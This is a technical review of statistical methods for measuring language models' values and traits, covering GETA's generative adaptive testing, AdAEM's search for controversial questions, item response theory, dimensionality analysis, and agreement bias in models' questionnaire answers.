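Here x stands for the item texts, y the answers, d the pair (a, b), and q the estimators' output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term with p(y | θ, d) is the 2PL likelihood, and the term with p(x | d) trains the generator to reproduce an item's text from its parameters. The KL terms serve as prior distributions.

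The best item to request is the one that gives the most information at the current estimate of θ. An item's information peaks at its own location, b, where it equals a²/4, so the ideal item has b equal to the estimate and the steepest possible slope, a. Ordinary adaptive testing can only choose the best item in its pool, whereas GETA sets the target b to the estimate, draws a fairly large a, and has the generator write the item.

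A test begins with 50 items of medium difficulty and runs for ten rounds. In each round, the generator writes 100 items for a given model, using parameters within 0.5 of the target because it can't match the target precisely. All the models under test answer each item four times, and the item-parameter estimator then estimates each item's actual a and b. The ten items closest to the target are used to estimate the model's θ.

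Items that miss the target by more than 0.5 become training data for the generator, labeled with the parameters they turned out to have. For example, an item written for b = 2 that turns out to have b = 3 is still a correct example of an item at 3, and the original datasets may have had none. The system fine-tunes the generator again each time 640 such items accumulate, which happened two or three times per test.

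One published run shows the effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for virtue items. The estimate of θ was 1.51 after the first round. It fell to 1.41 after the second round, which included an item with an actual location of 1.28, and to 0.81 after the third, which included an item at 1.01.

Each model's final score uses only about 150 items, but the procedure takes a lot of computation. With eight models, ten rounds produce 8,000 new items, and each model answers every item four times, for a total of 256,000 responses.

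### How valid GETA's scores are

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral Medium, Mistral 7B, Orca 2 and two sizes of Llama 2, in versions from 2023 and early 2024. They compared the scores with two public safety leaderboards, with new items from GETA's generator, and with other datasets in unfamiliar formats. They also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They report correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts these back to ordinary correlations, assuming the paper used the usual formula, (r + 1)/2.

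| Version | Leaderboards | New items | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generator never retrained | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fixed pool, no generator | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Maximum likelihood in place of variational inference | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fixed pool and maximum likelihood | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement over an ordinary adaptive test (the bottom row) comes from the variational estimators. Adding the generator raises the correlation with the leaderboards by 0.05 and lowers the correlation with other datasets by 0.08. The generator helps most on the new items, but GETA's own generator wrote those items and other language models paraphrased them, so that comparison favours GETA. With only eight models, a single correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.96. The figures in the table are averages of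 several correlations, which should narrow the interval somewhat, but differences of 0.05 still mean little.

The results for social bias are more convincing. The fixed datasets ranked the smaller Llama 2 last of the eight models, and GETA ranked it first. When the researchers examined the two Llamas' responses, they found bias in 40% of the smaller model's and 81% of the larger model's, which agrees with one of the leaderboards. They suspect the larger model was following the instruction to choose between two options even when both were objectionable. If so, the bias score partly measures how readily a model disobeys a prompt.

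The researchers also tried two automatic attack generators, GPTFuzzer and SAP, which search for prompts that elicit harmful responses. All eight models scored close to zero on them. A test can't distinguish between models if they all fail it or all pass it, so matching difficulty to the model is an advantage of GETA.

### AdAEM: a search for disagreement

Duan and colleagues designed AdAEM for questions without an answer key. Their complaint about existing tests is that generic questions bring out only the values that developers train into nearly all models. Asked about investing in firefighting equipment, for example, both DeepSeek and GPT-4 are in favour, for the sake of security. The researchers accept that existing tests measure such shared values well enough, but a user who wants to choose between models learns nothing from them. AdAEM looks for the question x that maximizes

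JSD[p<sub>1</sub>(v | x), …, p<sub>K</sub>(v | x)] + (β/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> JS[p̂(v | x) ‖ p<sub>i</sub>(v | x)]

where p<sub>i</sub>(v | x) is the distribution of values v that model i expresses in response to x, p̂(v | x) is the distribution of values in the question's own wording, and β is a weight, which the researchers set to 1.

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of each model's distribution from the mixture of all of them. It is zero if all the models express the same values equally often. For two models and a single value, it is 1 bit if one model always expresses the value and the other never does, and 0.53 bits if they express it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers call the JSD term informativeness. The other term, disentanglement, is high when the models' values differ from those in the question. It is meant to penalize questions that lead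 models to express particular values, since a question that mentions security will get most models to talk about security.

A response consists of a stance (yes, no or neutral) and three reasons in order of importance. GPT-4o marks which of Schwartz's ten values each reason reflects, and the model being tested gets a 1 for every value that appears in at least one reason. The stance isn't scored, so two models that give opposite answers for the same reasons get identical scores.

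Closed models' probabilities aren't available, so the search approximates the objective from sampled responses. The working score rises with the number of values the models express and with the differences between their sets of values and between the wording of their reasons. The preprint subtracts the disentanglement term in this score but adds it in the objective, which may be a misprint. If the software also subtracts it, the search favours questions that already contain the values the models go on to express.

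The search starts from 1,535 general topics, such as overworking or renewable energy, and treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. At each step it picks the topic i with the highest value of

Q<sub>i</sub> + √(2 ln B / C<sub>i</sub>)

where Q<sub>i</sub> is the average reward of the questions written on that topic so far, C<sub>i</sub> counts the visits to it, and B is the total budget of 1,500 steps. The square root is large for topics with few visits, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first topic that pays well.

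Language models then write three new questions on the chosen topic, each involving a particular place, law or event. One question on money in politics compares German-style limits on campaign finance with unlimited contributions in the United States. Four cheap models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answer each draft, and a language model keeps rewriting it as long as each rewrite raises the estimated reward by more than 0.5. Most of the trial and error therefore uses only the cheap models. A panel of nine models then answers the finished question. It consists of the original four plus GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their answers determine the final reward, which updates Q<sub>i</sub>. With a larger budget, the questions earn higher rewards but come from fewer topics, which the researchers warn may reduce diversity.

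### What AdAEM's questions show

The search produced 12,310 questions that refer to 106 countries. Two graduate students compared 50 of these questions with human-written ones and rated AdAEM's more controversial (2.47 against 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 3) and slightly more reasonable.

Duan and colleagues then put the questions to 16 models and scored the answers with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. On each question, the models that express a given value count as beating those that don't, and a model's score for the value is its estimated win rate against the others. Models from the same family had similar profiles regardless of size, and reasoning models such as o3-mini differed noticeably from ordinary chat models.

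To show that AdAEM separates models better than three older tests, the researchers compared four models on all of them. The four had almost the same profile on the Schwartz Value Survey, a 57-item questionnaire, but clearly different profiles on AdAEM. The comparison favours AdAEM in two ways. Its questions were optimised to separate a panel of models that included all four. It also uses win rates, which show which model scores higher but not by how much, so a small but consistent difference can look like a large gap.

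The main evidence of validity is an experiment in which the researchers told o3-mini to reflect one value at a time. On average, the score for the requested value rose from 76 to 99, and scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. This shows that the test can detect a large, deliberate change, but not that the smaller differences between models' default answers are real. Without any instruction, o3-mini scored 99.6 on stimulation and 98.4 on tradition, which are opposed in Schwartz's theory. Duan and colleagues call the Schwartz Value Survey's results implausible because models scored alike on power and universalism, which are also opposed.

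### Answer spread and discrimination

AdAEM's informativeness term equals the mutual information between a response and the identity of the model that gave it, so it measures how much the values in a response reveal about which model wrote it. Item information measures how much a response reveals about θ. A question can have high informativeness but low item information, because a response may identify a model without placing it on any scale that other questions share.

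Suppose that four fictitious models, F, G, H and J, answer four questions, and that a 1 means the response appeals to security.

| Model | Flood walls | Fire codes | School exams | Rural trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| J | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread (JSD, in bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

If the models always answer this way, each question splits them into two pairs, which is the highest possible spread. But the questions about flood walls and fire codes split them the same way, which suggests a common trait. The other two splits are unrelated to that one and to each other. If this pattern held across several hundred models, the 2PL would give the flood wall and fire code questions a high discrimination and the other two a discrimination near zero.

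Keeping the questions on exams and trains also makes the test worse. On the flood wall and fire code questions alone, F and G each score 0, and H and J each score 2. Over all four questions, F scores 0, G scores 2, and H and J each score 3, so G looks closer to H than to F.

Spread can also undervalue a good item. A question on which only J appeals to security has a spread of 0.81 bits, less than any of the four in the table. But if J has the highest θ, that question may be very steep, with a location between H and J. It would then be needed in a test with few items in that region.

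The reliability figure for AdAEM doesn't show how many of its questions measure the same trait. Duan and colleagues split the questions randomly into five parts and obtained a Cronbach's α, a measure of agreement between the parts, of 0.90 out of a possible 1. But α rises as a test gets longer. If a score is a simple sum, a test of 12,310 questions reaches an α of 0.90 when the average correlation between two questions is only 0.0007. AdAEM's ratings are not simple sums, but they also average out a great deal of inconsistency over thousands of questions.

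### Differences that the rewards do not check

GETA at least requires its items to fit a common trait, but its target for a and b doesn't depend on what an item is about or whether it is well written. An item can be difficult because it is ambiguous or because the judge is wrong. The classifier that scores the answers was 89% accurate on an ordinary test set of everyday moral judgements and 66% accurate on a hard one, so items may become less trustworthy as they become more difficult. In one very difficult item, the question was whether an excuse was reasonable. All eight models condemned the offence instead, and 63 of 80 responses were counted as wrong. Jiang and colleagues present this as a failure of the models, but the models may have understood the question differently.

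Some of the disagreement AdAEM finds may be noise. When the researchers gave 800 questions to DeepSeek-V3 several times, the sets of values in its responses had an average overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical sets. That is fairly stable, but a search that keeps the questions with the most disagreement will also keep some where the labels differed by chance. Other disagreements may come from differences in knowledge. AdAEM deliberately uses recent and regional events, and a model that knows little about an event may fall back on generic reasons.

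Neither system accounts for whether a difference matters. If one of nine models would endorse cruelty and the other eight would not, the question has a spread of 0.50 bits. If five models mention tradition and four do not, the spread is 0.99 bits, though few users would care about the answer.

One remedy is to decide what a question should be about before looking for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started with value trade-offs, added versions that lean towards one side because neutral wording did not push models to extremes, and only then measured disagreement. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues derived their conflicts from Schwartz's theory and used the full set, whether or not the models differed, with 1,440 responses per model. Choosing the topic first makes it clear which values each question is supposed to bring out, but it also produces more questions that all models answer alike.

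A test builder could also use AdAEM to write the questions and IRT to select them. Duan and colleagues have released their questions and code, and GPT-4o's labels are already ones and zeros for each of the ten values, so the builder could fit a separate 2PL for each value. The 16 models tested so far are too few to estimate the parameters, so the builder would need to calibrate the questions on new models that were not used in AdAEM's search.

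## How many traits a pool of value items measures

The dimensionality of a pool is the number of distinct traits needed to explain the pattern of answers to its questions. This may differ from the number of value labels, because questions with ten different labels may all measure one trait, and questions that share a label may measure several. Fitting a separate 2PL for each value assumes that a question labeled "security" measures only security. Fitting one 2PL to the whole pool assumes that the dimensionality is one.

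### One trait fitted to two

Suppose a pool contains 30 items about autonomy and 10 about honesty. Any two items about the same trait correlate at 0.3, and items about different traits don't correlate, because a model's position on autonomy is unrelated to its position on honesty. The 2PL has only one θ, and the best fit makes it the autonomy trait because there are 435 pairs of autonomy items and 45 pairs of honesty items. The honesty items are unrelated to this θ, so they get discriminations near zero. A builder who keeps the most informative items will discard all ten, although each separates models on honesty as well as an autonomy item separates them on autonomy.

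If the two traits are correlated, the honesty items keep only a little discrimination. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) approximates an item's loading λ, its correlation with a trait, from its discrimination a as λ = a/√(1 + a²). An honesty item with a = 0.98 therefore has a loading of 0.7 on honesty. If honesty correlates at 0.5 with autonomy, the same item has a loading of 0.35 on autonomy, and its discrimination in the one-trait fit is about 0.37. Information depends on the square of a, so the item appears to lose about 85% of its information.

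When a pool measures two traits of roughly equal strength, θ can represent either trait or a mixture of the two, and a slightly different set of models may change which of these it represents. Comparing the predicted and observed shares of counted answers would not reveal this.

### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the items that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the items' correlation matrix, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of items. In the example, the autonomy items produce an eigenvalue of 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7 and the honesty items produce one of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The other 38 eigenvalues are 0.7 each. The strongest trait need not be an important one. Six near-paraphrases of one question, correlated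 at 0.8, have an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.0, so they would outrank the ten honesty items.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the bend where they level off. An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. But chance correlations easily produce eigenvalues above 1. With 100 models and 40 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.7.

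Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, compares the data with random tables of the same size. The analyst generates many of these tables and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the random ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses a variant that shuffles each item's answers among the models. Shuffling removes only the relationships between items and doesn't change how many models gave the counted answer to each item, which makes the comparison fairer for yes/no data.

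Scores on ability benchmarks often reflect a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, with a loading above 0.76 for every benchmark. A one-trait model is a reasonable approximation for ability benchmarks, but it is harder to justify for values because a high score on one value may come at the expense of another.

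### Factor analysis

PCA summarizes all the variance in the answers, including each item's own noise, while exploratory factor analysis models only the variance the items share. Factor analysis estimates a loading for every item on every factor, and the analyst interprets each factor by reading the items that load highly on it. Because the analysis can return a factor with no meaning, the analyst also has to check whether each factor is interpretable.

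In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst uses a theory to specify in advance which items belong to which factor. The software then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations under that restriction, and fit indices measure the remaining mismatch. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no items are related. Its maximum is 1, and values below about 0.90 usually count as poor. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and values above about 0.08 to 0.10 usually count as poor.

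### Multidimensional models and held-out answers

Multidimensional item response theory extends the 2PL to D traits by giving each item a slope on every trait:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>D</sub>θ<sub>D</sub> + d)))

The intercept d serves the same purpose as the location b. Adding a trait always improves a model's fit to the data used to fit it, so a fair comparison uses held-out answers.

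One way to estimate the number of traits is to compare how well models with different numbers of dimensions predict hidden answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, does this for 2PL models with one to ten dimensions. It hides a fifth of the answers and predicts them from the rest, five times. Its main criterion is log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. If extra dimensions improve the predictions, one scale is not enough, but the improvement doesn't show what those dimensions measure. The audit therefore also fits models whose factors come from theory, to test whether a few interpretable factors account for the improvement.

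Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole models instead, which is closer to what a short test must do. They had found three factors by grouping benchmark scores, and they checked this result by letting every item load on any dimension in the matrix of 134 models and 5,055 items. The log-likelihood of the held-out models' answers rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The BIC favoured two dimensions. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters less and uses only the fitted data, kept improving up to four dimensions, where the model had about 25,000 free parameters. The results seem to support at least two dimensions, but support for a third depends on the criterion.

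### Residual correlations

Another test is to fit a one-trait model and check how strongly the items still correlate after removing the effect of θ. If θ accounts for everything the items have in common, the remaining correlations should be close to zero. In the autonomy example, the honesty items would still correlate with one another at 0.3, which reveals the second trait. If only two items in a large pool remain correlated, they are more likely to be near-duplicates than evidence of another trait.

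Sharma and colleagues used residual correlations to check the subject labels of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They compared pairs of items from the same subject with pairs from different subjects. The same comparison would work for value labels. If "tradition" is a trait of its own, responses to the tradition items should still correlate with each other after accounting for the overall θ.

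### When items outnumber models

Tests of language models usually have far more items than respondents, whereas human tests usually have far fewer. The shortage of respondents rules out some statistical tests and weakens others. The answers of N models can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. Sharma and colleagues had 29 models and 428 multiple-choice items, so their correlation matrix had at most 28 eigenvalues above zero. This matrix cannot be inverted, and they ruled out confirmatory factor analysis because its fit indices would have been invalid.

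They used four simpler statistics and simulated thousands of datasets of the same size to learn how each statistic behaves. Some simulations had one ability behind all eight subjects, and others had two or three correlated abilities.

| Statistic | Observed | Average with one simulated ability | Detection rate for abilities correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first three components explained by subject | 0.035 | 0.031 | 79% |
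| Excess residual correlation within subjects (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Median correlation between accuracy in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |

In the simulations, a single ability is enough to produce the 0.81 in the last row, because estimates from a few dozen items and 29 models are noisy. That figure is therefore not evidence of partly separate abilities. Only the third row contradicts a single ability, since just 0.6% of the one-ability simulations gave a median as low as 0.43. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates and that models' rankings still shift somewhat between subjects. They cannot rule out separate abilities that are nearly identical, because their best statistic detected abilities correlated at 0.9 only about a third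 of the time.

Anyone building a value test with a few dozen models and several hundred items faces the same limits. Simulating a one-trait pool of the same size takes little compute and shows how much apparent structure arises by chance.

### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

The main uncertainty for value questions is which trait a one-trait fit would pick out. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people. Eleven of these, including a 30-item Schwartz questionnaire, covered values and attitudes, and the rest covered personality, emotion, thinking style, relationships and mental health. Each prompt contained one item, and the model had to reply with a single number. The main version of the prompt did not specify who was supposed to answer.

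The researchers first extracted the leading factor or component of each questionnaire and used its weights to give every model one score per questionnaire. They then ran a PCA on the table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value. A questionnaire about empathy had the strongest correlation, 0.95.

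These percentages describe summaries of the questionnaires rather than the full matrix of some 1,350 items, and the summaries omit a lot. The Schwartz questionnaire, for example, had three factors worth keeping, but its summary used only the first, which accounted for 41% of the squared loadings of the three, so most of what might have distinguished one value from another was lost before the second step. The procedure may also inflate the leading component, because a tendency that affects all the questionnaires could be the strongest factor in many of them and would then be carried into the second step while more specific factors were dropped.

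Some summaries also rest on very few models, because the researchers estimated the weights only from models that had answered every item. Only two models had done so on a questionnaire about coping with stress, so one component necessarily explained 100% of the variance. On the HEXACO, a 100-item personality inventory, the procedure retained 30 dimensions from 31 models, the maximum its cap allowed.

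### What the first component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the Pinocchio dimension and, based on three analyses, interpret it partly as a readiness to claim inner experience.

The first related the wording of each item to the item's correlation with the component. Models with high scores tended to agree more with items about bodily symptoms and emotional distress. The relationship was weak, and wording accounted for about 7% of the variation between items.

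In the second, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree because some claim feelings and others don't, much of the disagreement should disappear when they no longer speak for themselves. Disagreement fell on most items, with the typical variance down by about 61%, but it fell most on a group that included items about imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score weighted toward the items with the largest drops correlated at 0.86 with the component. Both scores use the same neutral answers, so some correlation was expected.

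For the third, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. Among the 289 items available for analysis, those with more inner-life content had higher correlations with the component, and those that made the respondent look good (social desirability) had lower ones. Both associations remained in a regression on all six properties, where social desirability had the larger coefficient (−0.41, against 0.23 for inner life). Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance between items in their associations with the component, not 22.1% of the differences between models.

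Most of the variation between items is therefore unexplained, and some of the strongest associations are hard to reconcile with the interpretation. "How I dress is important to me" correlates at −0.82 with the component, and feeling hurt by criticism also correlates negatively with it. Seven of the ten most negative items come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which originally ran from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the researchers did not reverse that scale, these seven correlations have the wrong sign, and the items fit the interpretation better than they seem to.

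Models from the same developer can score very differently on the component, so it does not simply separate developers. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, the lowest of all, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The component also appears under more than one prompt. When the researchers asked models to answer as themselves, using functional analogs of human experience, the leading component explained 41.3% of the variance.

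Pruning a pool of first-person statements by discrimination on such a component could therefore keep the questions about inner experience and discard those about values, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. Models' answers to the Schwartz item "I seek out pleasure in life" varied 16 times as much under the neutral prompt as when they simulated a human, and answers to another Schwartz item, "I value my creativity and individuality", varied 13 times as much. The typical ratio was about 2.5. An item response model might give both items a high discrimination because some models claim pleasure and creativity for themselves and others do not, whatever priority they give to either in practice. Both items would then look useful under any selection rule based on a and b, so a test builder has to read the selected items as well as their parameters. Separating this habit of answering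 from a value requires extra items or a different model of the answers.

### Human factors in GPT's answers

An earlier paper, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024), also raised doubts about human questionnaires. It compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from a 60-item version of the HEXACO and a questionnaire on dark traits such as sadism and entitlement.

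The six-factor HEXACO structure fitted the human answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75, but exploratory analysis recovered most of the expected groupings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the confirmatory analysis produced correlations between factors above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. In the exploratory analysis of both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. This suggests that the models' answers depended more on how an item was phrased than on which trait it belonged to. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, so no factor analysis was possible.

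Average scores would not have shown any of this. GPT-4's scores for honesty and humility correlated negatively with its scores for dark traits, as people's do, and a researcher could have taken that as evidence that the questionnaires worked.

The study has limited bearing on item selection, however, because it treated repeated samples from one model as a population. Its factors describe how a single model's answers vary between runs, and much of that variation comes from random sampling. Differences between models could have a clear structure even if the variation within each model does not. Peereboom and colleagues note that if a model is more like an individual than a population, its answers may not vary enough to reveal a factor structure.

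### Five value factors from free text

The questionnaires above assume human traits. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive the traits from what models write. It adapts a method from personality psychology that starts from the words in a language, on the assumption that people have words for the differences that matter to them.

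The researchers collected text from several earlier studies of language models, and a model trained for the purpose named the values behind each passage. Where values were near-synonyms, they kept the more frequent term, which reduced the list from 1,183 values to 123. They wrote one request for advice for each value and gave all 123 requests to 33 language models, each with 21 system prompts, making 693 "subjects". Other language models split the responses into short statements and judged how strongly each statement supported or opposed each value. In a PCA of these scores, the scree plot bent at the fifth or sixth component, and the researchers kept five components, citing their reliability.

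| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Cronbach's α |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

All five reliabilities exceed the customary minimum of 0.7, but they are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed some values to get clear loadings and good reliability. Reliability differs between factors mostly because some factors contain more values than others. Social responsibility combines 43 values and rationality only four, but their α figures imply similar average correlations between values, about 0.34 for social responsibility and 0.39 for rationality.

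As a second check, Ye and colleagues measured 17 models on two very different sets of prompts, one from psychometric work and one designed to provoke unsafe responses. Within each model, the five scores from the two sets correlated at 0.87 on average. A model's profile therefore has a similar shape in both settings, but the differences between models may be less stable. If every model scores high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking on both sets, the correlation will be high for all of them even if their ranking on each trait changes.

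The confirmatory analysis is weaker. On held-out data, the five factors had a CFI of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 0.23 for his ten basic values. All three are well below 0.90, the usual threshold for acceptable fit. On RMSEA, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse than either version of Schwartz's system (0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11). The comparison also puts Schwartz's theory at a disadvantage, because an automatic measure of similarity in meaning assigned the 123 values to his categories.

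A larger reservation is that much of the variation among the 693 subjects came from their instructions. Of the 21 system prompts, 20 told the model to desire something in particular, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules. A model told to want excitement will favour adventure, boldness and thrill-seeking together, which produces a risk-taking factor whether or not the 33 models differ in risk-taking by default. Calibrating value items requires knowing the structure of the models' default differences, and the five factors are at best a hypothesis about it.

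Even so, the method is less affected than the questionnaires by a model's readiness to claim inner experience, because a model can advise a user on whether to take a risky job without claiming any feelings of its own. The number of traits a pool measures depends on the format of its questions and on the respondents, as well as on the topics.

### Scales, general factors and multidimensional models

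A builder who finds more than one trait in a pool has three reasonable ways to continue.

Separate scales are the simplest option. The builder assigns each item to one value, fits a 2PL to each group and sets the number of items per value in advance. When choosing items, the builder then compares the ten honesty items only with one another. This method needs the fewest parameters, so it is probably the best choice when only a few dozen models are available. But a tendency that affects all the items will appear in every scale, so the scores may correlate for reasons unrelated to values.

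A bifactor model separates the common part from the rest. As *AI Cartography* (2026) describes it for benchmarks, each item depends on a general factor that affects all items and on one specific factor that affects only its own group:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a<sub>g</sub>θ<sub>g</sub> + a<sub>s</sub>θ<sub>s</sub> + d)))

The model requires all the factors to be uncorrelated. The paper describes this as unlikely for human abilities, and it is about as unlikely for values such as tradition and conformity.

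*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes two statistics that summarize a bifactor fit. Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that the factors explain, and analysts sometimes treat a test as essentially one-dimensional when this share is above 0.7. Omega-hierarchical is the reliability of the total score as a measure of the general factor alone. If 20 items in four groups of five each load 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on their group's specific factor, the explained common variance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and omega-hierarchical is 0.85.

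Such figures would justify reporting a single score in an ability test, but in a value test they might be a reason not to. If the general factor is a readiness to claim inner experience, the specific factors measure the values, and the builder should choose items with a high a<sub>s</sub> rather than a high a<sub>g</sub>.

A full multidimensional model estimates from the data which items belong together. This is useful for items that involve two values at once, as most dilemmas do. The selected items then have to provide information about every trait. Ten items with a slope of 2 on autonomy and 0 on honesty, each answered with probability one half, give a standard error of 0.32 for autonomy and no information about honesty. Five such items and five with the slopes reversed give a standard error of 0.45 for each trait. A rule that minimizes the sum of the two standard errors would choose the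 second test, so it would keep honesty items without a quota.

The drawbacks of using several traits are that the model has more parameters to estimate and its axes are not fixed. Unless the builder fixes some slopes, the traits can be rotated into others that fit equally well, and someone still has to decide what each trait means. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) combines a general factor with further factors learned from the answers, and pulls the solution towards a single trait to keep it stable when data are scarce. This is sensible for abilities, where one factor usually dominates. For values, it would pull the estimates towards whatever the language models differ on most, which is a milder form of the original problem.

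## Agreement habits, social desirability and refusal

Language models may differ more in how they answer questions than in what they value. Suppose half the models in a calibration agree with almost any statement and the other half with almost none. Every statement in the pool then separates the two halves sharply, so the 2PL gives every statement a high discrimination, whatever it is about. Agreeing with everything is a response style, a habit of answering that does not depend on an item's content. Models may also choose the answer that makes the best impression, or decline to answer. These two habits do depend on content, but they can make an item look just as informative without revealing what a model values.

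### Separating agreement from the trait

Reverse-keyed items can expose an agreement habit. A model that values autonomy agrees that adults should choose their own friends and disagrees with a helmet law, while a model that agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a formula. They treat an answer as the sum of a trait θ, a bias s towards one end of the scale, and noise. Measured from the midpoint of the scale, and ignoring noise, a model's average answers are

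F = θ + s on the forward-keyed items, where agreement counts towards the high end of the trait

R = s − θ on the reverse-keyed items, before anyone reverses their scores

Half the difference, (F − R)/2, estimates the trait, and half the sum, (F + R)/2, estimates the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones has F = 1.0 and R = 0.4, so its estimated trait is 0.3 above the midpoint and its estimated bias is 0.7. With only forward-keyed items, the trait estimate would have been 1.0.

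The two averages also show what the models differ in. If trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance of σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>s</sub>², and their covariance is σ<sub>s</sub>² − σ<sub>θ</sub>². Their correlation across models is therefore

r = (σ<sub>s</sub>² − σ<sub>θ</sub>²) / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>θ</sub>²)

and the share of the variance due to bias is

σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>s</sub>²) = (1 + r)/2

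The correlation r is −1 if the models differ only in the trait and 1 if they differ only in the bias. With r = 0.6, bias accounts for 80% of the variance. Noise moves r towards zero, which moves the estimated share due to bias towards one half.

### Bias in 56 language models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight and ten proprietary models on 29 instruments. Five were personality scales from a 300-item inventory, and 24 were measures of risk-taking that included questionnaires and choices between gambles. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people who completed the personality inventory and 1,507 who completed the risk measures.

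| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward- and reverse-keyed averages (five personality scales) | 0.61 to 0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of variance due to bias (same scales) | 81–90% | 9–16% |
| Correlation between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and its average inter-item correlation (29 instruments) | −0.95 | −0.41 |

People who agree with the forward-keyed items tend to disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, as they should, but language models that agree more with one kind also agree more with the other. Even without the five models that gave the same number for every personality item, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.74, which puts the bias share at 78 to 87%. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, so trouble with negated sentences does not explain the pattern.

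The last row of the table shows that high reliability figures can be misleading. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's α was between 0.85 and 0.96. Researchers would normally take such values as evidence of a coherent trait, but on balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and α was as low as −0.52.

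The bias is weaker in the proprietary models, which included Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. They were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate a separate bias share with any confidence. The share is also relative, so even a small bias will dominate if developers have trained their models to be equally agreeable. But relative size is what matters for telling models apart. The study did not cover values, but value questionnaires use the same rating scales.

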